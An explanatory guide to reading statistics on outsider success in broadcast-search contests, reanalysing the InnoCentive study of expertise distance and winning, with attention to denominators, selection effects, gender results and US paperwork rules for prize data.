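# How to read statistics on outsider success in broadcast search

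## What broadcast search is and what is claimed about outsiders

Broadcast search means publishing a problem, along with a prize and the criteria a solution must meet, so that anyone can attempt it. A firm stuck on a research problem would normally pick a contractor or consultant and pay for the effort. In broadcast search, people who think they can solve the problem come forward, and the firm pays only if it accepts a solution.

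The best-known statistics on the method come from InnoCentive, a website that the drug company Eli Lilly launched in June 2001. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 problems that 26 firms from ten countries had posted there, and found that people whose expertise lay further from a problem's field were more likely to win. An earlier draft, *The Value of Openness in Scientific Problem Solving* (Lakhani, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2006), dates the problems to between June 2001 and January 2005. Journalists, bloggers and other researchers have since quoted the finding, not always accurately, as evidence that outsiders can beat specialists at hard science.

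### How InnoCentive worked

The firm that wanted a problem solved was called the seeker. Most seekers had already tried to solve theirs in their own laboratories, some for years. The seeker's scientists worked with InnoCentive's staff on a statement of two or three pages, written so that scientists from other fields could follow it. The statement gave the solution criteria, the deadline and the prize. Clear criteria mattered a great deal. Darren Carroll, a former chief executive of InnoCentive, told Lab Manager, in *Open Innovation Becoming Key to R&D Success*, that the company started with synthetic organic chemistry instead of biology because it could frame the chemistry questions better.

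Prizes ran from $2,000 to $105,000 and averaged just under $30,000. For most problems, the seeker required reduction to practice, meaning the solver had to show experimentally that the solution worked. For the rest, a solution on paper was enough.

Lakhani's lecture slides, *The Case for Enabling Distributed Innovation*, give an example from the first month. A seeker wanted a way to make 4-(4-hydroxyphenyl)butanoic acid in two steps or fewer, with an overall yield above 80%, a purity above 95% and a cost below $100 a kilogram. Solvers had until the end of November 2001 to send in two grams of the solid, and the prize was $25,000. Of the 221 people who expressed interest, ten from seven countries sent in chemicals, and a retired scientist with a laboratory in his back yard won. Lakhani does not give the winner's field, and although he seems an unlikely winner, a retired scientist who can make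 a butanoic acid to order at home may well be a chemist.

InnoCentive let anyone with an email address register as a solver, without screening, and the number of solvers passed 80,000 during the study period. The term "solver" therefore includes people who never attempted a problem. Each week InnoCentive emailed solvers the new problems. Solvers at first saw only an abstract, and had to accept an agreement on confidentiality, payment and intellectual property before opening the full statement. Those who did so are called downloaders, and downloaders who sent in a solution are called submitters. Submitters did not know who else was working on the problem or how many solutions had already come in.

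InnoCentive's staff forwarded the submissions that met the stated requirements to the seeker's scientists, who judged them without knowing who had sent them. The seeker could pay one submitter, several or none, and for most problems it paid none. Winners transferred the rights to their solutions after their employers had waived any claim to them. Unpaid submitters kept their rights, and InnoCentive could audit a seeker's laboratories to enforce this.

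Over the whole period, 14,659 people opened at least one full problem statement, 993 submitted something and 59 won. Nearly all of the drop came from people deciding that a problem was not for them, and seekers judged only the submissions.

### Why an outsider might win

Jeppesen and Lakhani explain how outsiders can succeed with a theory taken largely from Lu Hong and Scott Page, who model groups of problem solvers mathematically. A solver brings a perspective, which is a way of representing the problem, and a heuristic, which is a method of searching for an answer within that representation. How hard a problem is depends partly on the representation. In polar coordinates (a distance and an angle), a circle around the origin is simply *r* = *c* but a rectangle is complicated, while in Cartesian coordinates the rectangle is easy and the circle takes more work. If everyone in a field represents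 a problem in the same unhelpful way, they will all get stuck in the same place, and someone from another field may not. Most new perspectives will still be useless for any given problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani follow Page in saying that a solver has to be both different and relevant, and they consider the odds for any one solver quite low. Broadcasting helps because it brings in many solvers with different tools, one of whom may have the right one. This theory contrasts with a simpler expectation. People mostly solve problems with methods they already know, so a chemist should beat a biologist at chemistry, and broadcasting should help mainly by finding chemists the seeker had never heard of.

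InnoCentive's records contain at least one case that fits this theory well. A drug laboratory could not interpret a pathology in one of its studies, and leading toxicologists inside and outside the firm could not help. According to Lakhani and colleagues, a scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography solved the problem within weeks, using methods common in her field. Another of their cases is more mixed. Four people won prizes for finding a polymer delivery system. Three were an aerospace physicist, the owner of a small agribusiness and an industrial scientist, but the fourth specialized in delivering drugs through the skin and so seems less of an outsider.

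The standard illustration dates from 1714, when the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a practical way of finding a ship's longitude at sea and set the required accuracy in advance. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser to the board that judged the entries, held that only astronomy could provide such a method. More than a hundred proposals came in. John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker from Yorkshire, eventually won with a clock that kept good enough time on a moving ship.

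The story is weaker evidence about outsiders than it looks. Harrison was an outsider to astronomy, but the winning solution was a clock, and he made clocks. Whether he counts as an outsider depends on whether longitude is treated as a problem in astronomy or in timekeeping. Jeppesen and Lakhani add that his design differed markedly from those of the leading clockmakers, which helps their case somewhat. Accounts also differ on his trade. On Lakhani's slides he is an "unknown cabinet maker", and in Burke's *How An Innovation Challenge Advances Scientific Research* (2011), an article for the New York Academy of Sciences, he is a self-educated watchmaker. None of these accounts gives the trades of the people who submitted the other hundred-odd proposals. If most of them were also outsiders to astronomy, the success rate for outsiders was about one in a hundred.

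### The claim as it circulates

Jeppesen and Lakhani state the claim carefully in the abstract of their 2009 study, where they write that winning was "positively related to increasing distance" between the solver's field and the problem's. This describes a trend among people who had already chosen to submit. Later in the paper, they warn against extending the trend to extreme distances. Solvers who thought themselves very far from a problem may never have entered, so the data may cover only the rising part of a curve that falls at greater distances. They also found that women who submitted won more often than men, a result most popular versions leave out, and they treat this as a second, social kind of marginality.

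Lakhani and colleagues were less guarded in the 2006 draft, writing that the further a problem lay from the solvers' field, "the more likely they were to solve it", without the warning about a curve. Early coverage made a more modest claim about distance. Open Access News' *Open source science* (2006), which passed on an interview with Lakhani from a Harvard Business School publication, described the successful outsiders as people with expertise "at the periphery of a problem's field". For a chemistry problem, that would include a biochemist but not an astronomer. Forbes (2017) was similarly modest, saying that a random outsider will not necessarily beat the experts, but that people in adjacent fields may do so on problems that need a new insight.

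Trade press coverage left out this limit. Government Executive's *Up to the Challenge*, an article on NASA's prize competitions, credits Lakhani with the finding that competitors from outside a challenge's main field are more likely to win than those inside it, and quotes him as saying, "The more distant the field the better." The article's main example is Peter Homer, who won $250,000 from NASA for designing an astronaut's glove while he was managing a community center. But Homer was a mechanical engineer by background and had once worked on satellites for General Electric.

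Burke's article gives the most precise version of the claim, and the hardest to account for. Citing studies by Lakhani, Burke writes that winning solutions are most likely to come from people whose expertise is "six disciplines removed" from the problem. Jeppesen and Lakhani asked submitters to rate how far the problem lay from their own field, from 1 (inside it) through 4 (at its boundary) to 7 (outside it), a rating they call expertise distance. They did not count disciplines. The phrase may come from the six steps between the bottom and top of that scale, but this is a guess. Whatever its origin, the phrase should not appear in anything that cites the InnoCentive study.

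Other writers changed the kind of claim as well as its strength. Digital Tonto's *The New Era Of Mass Collaboration* (2017) says that solutions on InnoCentive "almost never" came from the field where the problem arose, and that chemists rarely solved chemistry problems. It attributes this to an early observation by Alph Bingham, the Eli Lilly executive behind InnoCentive, and his team, so the claim may not rest on the study. But the claim is inconsistent with the study's results. The average submitter in the survey gave a distance of 2.9, and the correlation that Jeppesen and Lakhani report implies about 3.3 for the average winner. Both are short of the boundary.

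The strongest claim that knowledge is a handicap appears in *The Power of Outsiders* (Sampson, 2017), a blogger's notes on a podcast with the author Scott Sonenshein. According to these notes, research shows that the more someone knows in a scientific domain, the less likely they are to solve a problem, and that a biologist is more likely than a chemist to solve a chemistry problem. The InnoCentive study does not support this. About 65% of the surveyed submitters had doctorates, and prior familiarity with the problem neither significantly helped nor hurt their chances of winning. Open Letters Monthly's *The New Road to Meritocracy?*, a review of Jeff Howe's book *Crowdsourcing*, similarly points out that one of the book's supposed amateurs is a specialist with a doctorate.

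Scholarly papers can overstate the study's findings too. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (Duhaime, Bond and colleagues, 2019) cites it as an analysis of 12,000 scientists' activity which found that the best ideas came from women and from people in a different field, such as a chemist solving a biology problem. The figure of 12,000 is correct for people who opened a problem statement and whose names the researchers could classify, but expertise distance is known for only 320 of them. The citation also presents a trend across a seven-point scale as a finding about where the best ideas come from.

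### Denominators and selection effects

Two ideas help most in distinguishing these versions, and one example illustrates both. A radio station plays a recording of birdsong and offers a prize to callers who can name the bird. Suppose 1,000 people are listening and 100 of them are birdwatchers. Fifty of the birdwatchers call, many of them on a hunch, and 20 are right. Most of the other 900 listeners have no idea and don't call. Ten of them do, mostly people who have that bird in their garden, and six are right.

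Birdwatchers gave 20 of the 26 right answers about birdsong. Among callers, 40% of birdwatchers were right, compared with 60% of the others. Among all listeners, 20% of birdwatchers won, compared with less than 1% of everyone else. All three figures are correct, but they have different denominators (the group one divides by). The first is a share of wins, which doesn't show how many people in each group tried. The other two are win rates, with callers and listeners as their respective denominators.

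The 60% also shows a selection effect, a pattern that comes from how cases got into the data rather than from the cause being studied. The non-birdwatchers who called did well because those who would have been wrong did not call, not because knowing little about birds helped them name the bird. Something similar could have happened at InnoCentive, where an insider might submit a half-promising idea while an outsider submitted only a method that plainly fitted. Jeppesen and Lakhani recognized this risk and used a statistical correction, which also needs to be checked.

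Digital Tonto's line about chemists describes a share of wins. Jeppesen and Lakhani compare win rates among submitters. Sampson's notes concern what a biologist or a chemist could do if given the problem, and testing this would require giving the problem to people who had not volunteered.

Anyone who wants to cite a figure of this kind, or to judge someone else's citation, can work through these checks in order:

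1. Go back to the original study. Find out what the researchers measured and how large the effect was.
2. Identify the denominator: winners, submitters, downloaders or all solvers.
3. Look at which problems the seekers posted, and how many of them anybody solved.
4. Ask who chose to enter, and which of those people answered the survey.
5. Find out how the researchers measured distance from the field, and who did the rating.
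6. Compare the result with later studies, especially those on other platforms.
7. If the writer carries the figure over to another field, such as research on the safety of AI systems, ask whether anyone has counted the outsiders who tried there and got nowhere.

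## Reading the original study: what was measured and how large the effect is

The finding about outsiders is one coefficient in one regression, which Jeppesen and Lakhani estimated from the survey answers of 320 people. They published it in *Organization Science* in 2010, but some citations give 2009 because the free manuscript carries that date. Two earlier analyses of the same survey each contain figures that the 2010 paper leaves out and that help in judging how large the effect is. They are a 2006 draft by Lakhani and colleagues, which some people cite as a 2007 working paper, and Lakhani's 2006 MIT doctoral thesis, *The Core and the Periphery in Distributed and Self-Organizing Innovation Systems*.

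### The people in the data

InnoCentive's records showed which problem statements a solver had opened, whether the solver had submitted anything, and whether the submission had won. They also listed the scientific interests each solver had ticked when registering. They did not show how far a problem lay from a solver's expertise, so the researchers emailed a 20-minute online survey to all 993 submitters, reminding each one of a particular problem and linking to its statement and the person's own submission. The submitter then rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, how far the problem lay from their expertise. Jeppesen and Lakhani report 377 replies, of which 320 were complete enough to use. These 320 people had worked on 93 of the 166 problems.

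Each person appears in the data once. The researchers asked anyone who had ever won about their latest winning submission, and everyone else about their latest submission. Someone with one win and five failures therefore counts as a winner, and the data omit the five failures. About 12% of the 320 people were winners in this sense, which is a rate per person, not per submission.

The paper gives two slightly different counts of those winners. The text lists 39, 32 men and seven women, but the table of descriptive statistics gives the share of winners as 0.119, which is 38 of 320. The difference of one person does not affect the results. Either way, all the evidence from this study on distance and winning comes from fewer than 40 winners.

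People tend to remember a much bigger number, the "over 12,000 scientists" in Jeppesen and Lakhani's abstract. The exact figure is 12,786, which excludes downloaders who registered with only initials.

All 12,786 people appear in the first of the study's two equations, which predicts who submits a solution. Its inputs are the size of the prize, whether the seeker required reduction to practice, how many problem statements the person had already opened, the person's sex and ethnicity, and whether the problem's discipline was among the person's listed interests. It counts only the 320 survey respondents as having submitted, and it is used to correct the second equation for the fact that people choose whether to submit. The second equation predicts who wins and is the only one that includes expertise distance. It covers only the 320 respondents, so the 12,000 figure overstates the relevant sample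 about fortyfold.

### The published coefficient

The second equation is a probit, a type of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. It adds up a score for each person and converts it into a probability using the bell curve. The same change in score therefore moves a probability near one half more than it moves a small probability. Besides distance, the score depends on the hours a person worked, their familiarity with similar problems, the number of interests they had listed, whether those interests matched the problem's discipline, and their sex.

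The coefficient on distance is 0.087, with a standard error of 0.045. The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary from sample to sample. By convention, an estimate is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. Here the ratio is 1.93, but Jeppesen and Lakhani still mark the result as significant at the 5% level. In a version of the model without the solver's sex, the coefficient is 0.085 and the standard error 0.044. The ratio is again 1.93, but they mark this result as significant only at the 10% level. Rounding in the printed figures could explain the difference. Both estimates are very close to the 5% threshold, and the usual 95% range around 0.087 runs from about zero to about 0.175.

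Jeppesen and Lakhani write that each step up the distance scale raises "the odds of creating a winning solution" by 3.3% (standard error 0.017, significant at the 10% level). The word "odds" looks like a slip, and the 3.3 is almost certainly a change in probability, in percentage points. Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of not winning, and a probit coefficient of 0.087 raises them by roughly 15% or more, whatever the starting point. The same coefficient can raise a probability by at most 3.5 percentage points (0.087 times 0.399, the height of the bell curve at its peak).

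Even then, it applies to someone whose chance of winning is not far from one half, and only 12% of the respondents won. For someone starting at 12%, a coefficient of 0.087 adds a little under two points, a figure calculated here rather than published. The gap probably arises because the selection correction makes the 3.3 describe a typical downloader who was made to submit, while the respondents had chosen to.

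Distance and familiarity are negatively correlated (−0.41), as one would expect. Since the equation includes both, the coefficient on distance compares people who were equally familiar with the type of problem. The coefficient on familiarity is 0.086, but its standard error of 0.055 is too large for the result to be significant. Taken at face value, one more step of familiarity helped a submitter about as much as one more step of distance. This fits Page's requirement that a solver be both different and relevant.

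Winners also tended to list fewer scientific interests (a coefficient of −0.015, significant at the 10% level). If the pattern is real, successful outsiders tend to be specialists in another field rather than generalists.

Another variable relevant to outsiders is whether the problem's discipline matched the solver's listed interests. This variable comes from InnoCentive's records rather than from what solvers said about themselves. People with a match were more likely to submit but no more likely to win (the correlation between a match and winning was 0.006). The measure is crude, because the average respondent had ticked ten interests, and interest in a field doesn't imply expertise. Still, the case for outsiders would have been stronger if people without a match had won more often.

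### The average winner

The 2010 paper does not give the average distance for winners and for everyone else, which is probably what most readers would want to know first. The earlier figure of about 3.3 for winners comes from the published table, which has enough in it to work out both averages. Mean distance among the 320 was 2.884, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.794. The share who won was 0.119, with a standard deviation of 0.324, and the correlation between distance and winning was 0.088. When one of two variables is a yes or no, the correlation fixes the gap between the averages of the two groups:

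- gap between the averages: 0.088 × 1.794 ÷ 0.324 = 0.487
- average distance for winners: 2.884 + (0.881 × 0.487) = 3.31
- average distance for everyone else: 2.884 − (0.119 × 0.487) = 2.83

These averages are derived, but there are two ways to check them. Jeppesen and Lakhani publish separate averages for hours worked, 111.75 for winners and 33.49 for the others, and the same calculation, applied to the correlation for hours, gives 111.8 and 33.5. Lakhani's thesis also reports the distances directly, as 3.35 for winners and 2.79 for the rest, from a slightly different set of replies to the same survey.

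The average winner therefore still rated the problem as short of the boundary, which is 4 on the seven-point scale, but half a step closer to it than the average loser did. Lakhani adds that a majority of both groups rated the problem as either inside their field or at its boundary. But in the abstract of the 2006 draft, Lakhani and colleagues write that successful solvers solved problems "at the boundary or outside of their fields of expertise", which is true of some winners but not of the average one.

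The correlation can also be tested without the other variables. The test statistic is 0.088 × √(318 ÷ 0.992), or about 1.58, which gives a p-value of about 0.12 (also derived). If distance and winning were unrelated, a sample of this size would show a correlation at least this strong about one time in eight. The thesis gives a p-value of 0.06 for the direct comparison of the two averages.

A weak correlation can still matter in practice. A straight line fitted to the 320 responses (again derived from the table) rises by 1.6 percentage points per step, from a win rate of about 9% for people who put the problem squarely inside their field to about 18%, or double, for people who put it completely outside. However, the data are also compatible with a flat line, or with one more than twice as steep.

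### Hours worked

The correlation between hours worked and winning was 0.216, about two and a half times the correlation for distance. A correlation that strong would very rarely arise by chance in a sample of 320. In the full equation, the coefficient is 0.002 per hour, so roughly 40 extra hours of work, or one working week, went with the same increase in a submitter's chance of winning as one step of distance.

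The hours may not have caused the wins, because people carry on with an idea when they can see it is working and give up early when they are stuck. Participants also estimated their hours afterwards, when most of them would have known the result.

The winners' average is also unreliable. It is 74 hours in the thesis and the draft, compared with 36 for the others, but 112 in the 2010 paper. The longest reported time also rises, from 800 hours in the draft to 1,440 in the 2010 paper. A single winner who reported 1,440 hours would account for nearly all of the increase in the average, though this is an inference from the published figures. Lakhani and colleagues found a difference between winners and others even with the lower average of 74 hours (p = 0.009), so the relationship does not depend on that person.

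### The earlier regressions

In the 2006 draft, Lakhani and colleagues analyzed 295 respondents and found a coefficient on distance of 0.398 (p = 0.044). They report this as a 10% increase in the probability of winning for someone who rated the problem as completely outside their field. They read that figure off a curve running from inside the field to outside it, so the 10% seems to mean about ten percentage points across the whole scale. That is about 1.7 points for each of the scale's six steps, close to the slope derived above from the 2010 table.

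The draft's coefficient of 0.398 and the published paper's 0.087 are in different units, so the gap between them does not mean that the effect collapsed. The draft uses a logit, which gives coefficients nearly twice as large as those from a probit, the similar model used in the published paper. The draft's coefficients are also standardized, so 0.398 is the effect of one standard deviation of distance (about 1.8 steps), not of one step. Lakhani's thesis had fitted almost the same model as a probit, with a coefficient of 0.209 and a standard error of 0.104. Converting the 2010 coefficient to one standard deviation gives 0.087 × 1.794, or 0.156. If the thesis standardized distance in the same way as the draft, the estimate fell by about a quarter between the thesis and the published paper.

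Some of that fall may come from changes to the model. The two earlier regressions have no selection correction, and they include solvers' motives, which the 2010 equation leaves out. In the draft, several motives were stronger predictors of winning than distance was. The coefficients were 0.668 for intrinsic motivation (such as enjoying the problem or wanting an intellectual challenge), 0.559 for having free time, and 0.503 for wanting the prize money.

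The table puts the estimates together. All of them come from a single survey, so their agreement does not amount to replication.

| Analysis | People | Result for distance | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakhani, averages compared | survey respondents | 3.35 for winners, 2.79 for others | 0.06 |
| Lakhani, probit | 295 | 0.209 | below 0.05 |
| Lakhani and colleagues, logit | 295 | 0.398 per standard deviation | 0.044 |
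| Jeppesen and Lakhani, simple correlation | 320 | 0.088 | 0.12 (derived) |
| Jeppesen and Lakhani, full model | 320 | 0.087 per step | 0.05 |
| Jeppesen and Lakhani, full model without teams | 284 | 0.080 per step | 0.11 |

The last row comes from one of several checks that Jeppesen and Lakhani ran on their result. About a tenth of respondents had worked in teams, and the survey had not asked about their teammates' expertise. Adding a variable for teamwork changed nothing, but removing the 36 team entries raised the p-value from 0.05 to 0.11. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute this to the smaller sample, which is reasonable because the coefficient hardly changed. (The manuscript's text gives the coefficients as 0.87 before and 0.80 after, with the decimal point in the wrong place.) Still, the result was not very secure, since it lost significance when theent­ries removed included only three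 from winners who reported working in a team.

The other checks made no material difference to the results. Jeppesen and Lakhani re-estimated the standard errors using 100 random resamples of the data, limited the first equation to the 9,074 people who had opened one of the 93 problems the survey covered, and added a variable for holding a doctorate. The calculations appear sound, and the weakness is the small number of winners.

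Among 320 InnoCentive submitters who answered a survey, those who said the problem was further from their own field were somewhat more likely to have won. The association was borderline statistically significant.

### The cautions in the paper

Jeppesen and Lakhani acknowledge that solvers rated distance themselves, and that people in high-status and low-status fields might use the scale differently. They still think the ratings are probably accurate, because most of the solvers had doctorates and had spent about a week on the problem.

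Jeppesen and Lakhani also raise a possible bias in the judging. Seekers had failed to solve the problems themselves, so they may have favored solutions that looked different from their own attempts. If so, this preference would partly explain why outsiders won more often. The researchers note that the bias has a limit, since a firm would probably not pay for a solution too outlandish to use. Because they do not know why firms posted some problems and kept others back, they advise against extending the finding to every kind of problem firms face.

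Their most important warning is that the trend may reverse at large distances. They tested for a curve by adding a squared term for distance, and it was not significant. This is weak evidence that no curve exists, because with fewer than 40 winners and an average distance below 3, the sample probably contains too few people at 6 or 7 to reveal one.

Lakhani gives a similar warning in the thesis, calling it "an extreme interpretation" to conclude that firms should give their problems to experts from vastly different fields. He argues that the fields in the successful cases probably overlapped. His example is the crystallographer who solved the toxicology problem. Both fields have links to biology, so he expects their practitioners to share some training and methods, and he describes crystallography as a neighboring discipline.

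## Choosing a denominator: share of wins, win rate and the stages between

The regression on expertise distance compares submitters with other submitters, so it bears on only one of three statements that people often run together:

- Most winners were outsiders.
- Outsiders who entered won more often than insiders who entered.
- An outsider who hears of a problem is likely to solve it.

Jeppesen and Lakhani tested the statement about people who entered. Any one of the three statements can be true while the other two are false, because each depends on a different count. A researcher can show that most winners were outsiders by looking only at the winners. Comparing win rates requires a list of everyone who entered, sorted into outsiders and insiders. Saying what happens when an outsider hears of a problem also requires counting the outsiders who read it and did nothing.

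### From share of wins to win rate

A simple identity links a group's share of wins to its win rate:

share of wins = share of entrants × (the group's win rate ÷ the win rate of all entrants)

Suppose 1,000 people enter a set of contests and 100 of them win. Outsiders make up 80% of the entrants and 65% of the winners. They took most of the wins, but their win rate was less than half that of insiders. Of the 800 outsiders, 65 won (8.1%), compared with 35 of the 200 insiders (17.5%).

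We can compare the two groups' win rates using only the outsiders' share of wins and their share of entrants, without knowing the number of entrants. The ratio of outsiders to insiders is 65 ÷ 35 = 1.86 among wins and 80 ÷ 20 = 4 among entrants. Dividing 1.86 by 4 gives 0.46, the outsiders' win rate as a fraction of the insiders'. Outsiders have a higher win rate than insiders only when their share of wins is larger than their share of entrants.

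Outsiders will usually be in the majority on a site like InnoCentive, whatever their ability, because the site listed up to 60 scientific disciplines and most people are outside any given one. Jeppesen and Lakhani report that only 37% of downloaders had listed the discipline of their latest problem among their interests, even though the average downloader had listed about ten disciplines. To interpret a claim that chemists rarely solved the chemistry problems, a reader therefore needs to know how many of the entrants were chemists.

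A share of wins is useful to a seeker who is thinking of restricting a contest to specialists, because it shows what proportion of past solutions came from everyone else. In the invented example, outsiders produced 65% of the solutions, which matters to the decision even though most outsiders failed.

### The stages at InnoCentive

InnoCentive's records allow several win rates, depending on where one starts counting. The percentages below are derived from the published totals.

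| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage | Win rate from this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered solvers | up to 80,000 | | 0.07% |
| Downloaders | 14,659 | 18% | 0.4% |
| Submitters | 993 | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Winners | 59 | 5.9% | |

The 5.9% applies to someone with a solution ready to send, or to a seeker wondering how many submitters are worth paying. The 0.4% applies to someone who has opened a problem statement and not yet decided whether to work on it. The 0.07% comes closest to the chance for a person who merely hears about the problems, since all registered solvers got InnoCentive's weekly emails. It is only an approximation because many of the 80,000 joined late and saw few of the problems, and others presumably never read the emails.

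All three rates count people over about three and a half years, and many of those people looked at more than one problem, so the chance of winning on a single problem is lower. On average, 241 people opened a problem's full statement and 9.9 submitted something. The seekers gave 75 awards across the 166 problems (some people won more than once), which is about one award for every 22 submissions and one for every 530 openings. If all 80,000 solvers had been registered throughout, a given solver's chance of winning an award on a given problem would have been about one in 177,000. The real chance was somewhat higher because fewer solvers were registered in the early years.

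None of these rates is specific to outsiders, but they are low enough to rule out the claim that an outsider who hears of a problem is likely to solve it. Even if all 59 winners were outsiders and outsiders made up only a tenth of the registered solvers, fewer than one outsider in a hundred would have won anything. Near the end of their paper, Jeppesen and Lakhani likewise call a marginal person's chance of winning extremely low and add that the vast majority of such people will gain nothing from broadcast search.

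### Small chances in a large pool

Outsiders can win regularly even if each one has almost no chance. Suppose 20 specialists each have a 2% chance of solving a problem, while 10,000 outsiders each have a chance of one in 10,000. A specialist is 200 times as likely to succeed as an outsider. But on average the specialists will produce 0.4 solutions (20 × 0.02) and the outsiders one (10,000 × 0.0001), so about 70% of the solutions will come from outsiders.

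The chance that at least one person in a group succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is each person's chance and *n* is the number of people. This comes to 63% for the outsiders and 33% for the specialists. The formula assumes that people succeed or fail independently. If all 10,000 outsiders try the same wrong method, the last 9,999 add nothing, which is why Jeppesen and Lakhani care about solvers with different tools, not just more solvers.

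It is easy to confuse one person's chance of success with the chance that somebody succeeds. Jeppesen and Lakhani do this when they write that the odds for any given solver are low but that "those odds increase with each additional solver" who brings a different approach. Each such solver increases the chance that the problem gets solved, but does not improve the chances of the people already working on it and may take the prize from them.

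In one case from the 2006 draft, a drug company wanted a biomarker (a measurable biological sign) that would identify a particular group of patients, and its own scientists had failed to find one. Lakhani and colleagues report that 739 solvers from more than 20 countries and 15 fields took an interest, that the company received 30 proposals, and that a scientist in Argentina with a background in molecular biology won. They use the case to show the value of reaching many kinds of people, and it does show that. But it provides very little evidence about how good outsiders are, because the draft doesn't give the fields of the 738 solvers who did not win. It also isn't obvious that a molecular biologist is an outsider to biomarkers.

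Some evidence from InnoCentive suggests that larger pools helped. Solved problems attracted 16.8 submissions on average and unsolved ones 7.0, but people may send more solutions to easier problems. Lakhani and colleagues also ran a regression on 132 of the problems. The number of submissions clearly predicted success until they controlled for the submitters' scientific interests, which reduced its coefficient almost to zero (0.049, with a p-value of 0.88). The number of different interests among the submitters remained a strong predictor. The researchers suggest that variety matters more than numbers. That may be right, but each new submitter can raise but not lower the count of different interests, so the two measures overlap and 132 problems may be too few to separate them.

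Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied 9,661 software contests and found that competitors made less effort when they had more rivals. But more competitors also meant a better chance that at least one would find an exceptional solution. For the more uncertain problems, this outweighed the loss of effort, so a seeker with such a problem gains from a bigger crowd.

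### Women and men at InnoCentive

The study's finding that, among solvers who submitted, women won more often than men shows how much the choice of stage can matter with real data. Jeppesen and Lakhani published enough figures to repeat the comparison among downloaders. InnoCentive did not ask solvers for their sex, so the researchers used software to infer it from names and corrected the results with the survey answers. They could classify 12,786 downloaders, 15.6% of them women. The numbers of women and men who downloaded, and all the rates in this table, are calculated from their figures.

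| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaders | 1,995 | 10,791 |
| Submitters | 113 | 880 |
| Winners | 9 | 50 |
| Share of downloaders who submitted | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| Win rate among submitters | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Win rate among downloaders | 0.45% | 0.46% |

Among people who submitted a solution, women's win rate was 2.3 percentage points higher than men's, but among everyone who downloaded a problem, there was no difference. Women who downloaded a problem were less likely to submit a solution, which almost exactly offset their higher win rate among submitters.

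Jeppesen and Lakhani's main hypothesis for women's success is that women on the margins of the scientific establishment see problems in fresh ways. They also suggest that equally talented men were busy inside organizations, or that talented women used the contests to get recognition they could not get elsewhere. Finally, they suggest that women may enter only when they are very confident of winning, and cite experiments in which women were less willing to compete than equally able men.

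The downloader figures fit the confidence explanation well. If men had submitted at the same rate as women, there would have been about 611 male submitters instead of 880. If the 269 fewer submitters were all men who lost, the same 50 winners would give men a win rate of 8.2%, slightly above the women's. The whole gap could therefore come from a few hundred men submitting solutions that women in the same position would have kept to themselves, and the totals can be explained without a theory of fresh perspectives. This doesn't prove that the women who entered had no advantage in how they approached the problems. Opening a problem statement was also a choice, so the downloaders were themselves self-selected.

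The gap among submitters could also be due to chance. If women had won at the average rate, there would have been between six and seven female winners instead of nine. A gap at least this large would occur about one time in three even if women and men had the same underlying chance of winning (a derived figure). The published effect is much larger, at 23.4% and significant at the 1% level, but the equation used to predict who wins covers only people who answered the survey. In that sample, 7 of 32 women (22%) had won, compared with 32 of 288 men (11%). Seven of the nine winning women answered the survey but only 25 of the 104 losing women did, which alone makes women look more successful than they were among all submitters.

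The comparison among downloaders leaves out the 1,873 people who registered with only initials, none of whom submitted anything. If the share of women was the same in this group as among the other downloaders, counting them would lower both win rates by about an eighth and leave them equal. If most of them were women, perhaps because women more often preferred to hide their sex, women's win rate among downloaders would be lower than men's.

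The comparison cannot start one stage earlier, with everyone who registered, because the researchers did not classify people who never opened a problem.

### The missing test for expertise distance

The same test can't be run on outsiders because only submitters got the survey. The 13,666 people who opened a problem but submitted nothing never rated how far it was from their field.

The missing ratings could easily change the finding. In a linear fit to the survey responses, submitters who rated the problem completely outside their field won about twice as often as those who rated it squarely inside. If outsiders who opened a problem were half as likely as insiders to submit, the two groups would win equally often among everyone who opened it. If they were a third as likely, insiders would win more often. Both cases are plausible, because women who opened a problem were about 30% less likely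 than men to submit, and being in the wrong field would probably deter people more than that.

Whether the problem's discipline was among a solver's listed interests is a rough substitute that also covers people who did not submit. About 44% of submitters had a match, compared with 37% of downloaders. These shares imply that roughly 9% of downloaders with a match submitted, compared with 7% of those without one. Among the survey respondents, a match made no difference to winning. If that was true of all submitters, downloaders without a match won about three quarters as often as those with one.

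This estimate is derived from a crude measure, but it is the only available comparison of insiders and outsiders that starts from everyone who opened a problem. It favors the insiders.

### Contests that record only the winners

InnoCentive kept unusually good records. Many contest organizers publish the winners' backgrounds but nothing about the other entrants, so readers can calculate outsiders' share of wins but not their win rate.

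In the United States, the Paperwork Reduction Act may be part of the reason. According to *Does Open Innovation Open Doors for Underrepresented Groups* (Topcu, Zhang and Szajnfarber, 2023), organizers of most such challenges collected data only about winners because of the law. The paper could include losers because an earlier field experiment with NASA had recorded all 9,215 people who registered.

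The Act is meant to limit the burden of government forms. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), it generally applies when a federal agency wants information from ten or more people or organizations outside the federal government, and the agency must first get approval from an office within the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Cass Sunstein, who ran that office, told agency heads in a memo, *Social Media, Web-Based Interactive Technologies, and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2010), that they could invite solutions from the public and offer a prize without approval, as long as they collected only the information they needed to contact the entrants. The Act applied if they asked for demographic information or made entrants answer a set of questions to take part.

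According to OMB's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Challenges and Prizes* (2023), an agency can ask without approval which data sets went into an entry, because OMB treats the answer as part of the entry. But a question about the entrant's own field, which a study of outsiders needs, would probably require approval. InnoCentive's seven-point rating is one such question. Moving the contest to a private website doesn't remove the need for approval if the agency designs the contest or pays the prize. Making the questions optional doesn't remove it either, since *A guide to the Paperwork Reduction Act*, on Digital.gov, warns that voluntary collections are not automatically exempt.

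Agencies can still find out who entered. OMB tells agencies that run contests regularly to consider a generic clearance, a single approval that covers a series of similar collections. The Department of Commerce published a notice about extending one for its own contests, which covers information such as the software tools entrants used. But approval takes time and effort, and an agency can run a good contest without it. The Niskanen Center's *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act*, a critique from a Washington think tank, says the Act's long delays lead agencies to postpone or abandon collecting useful information.

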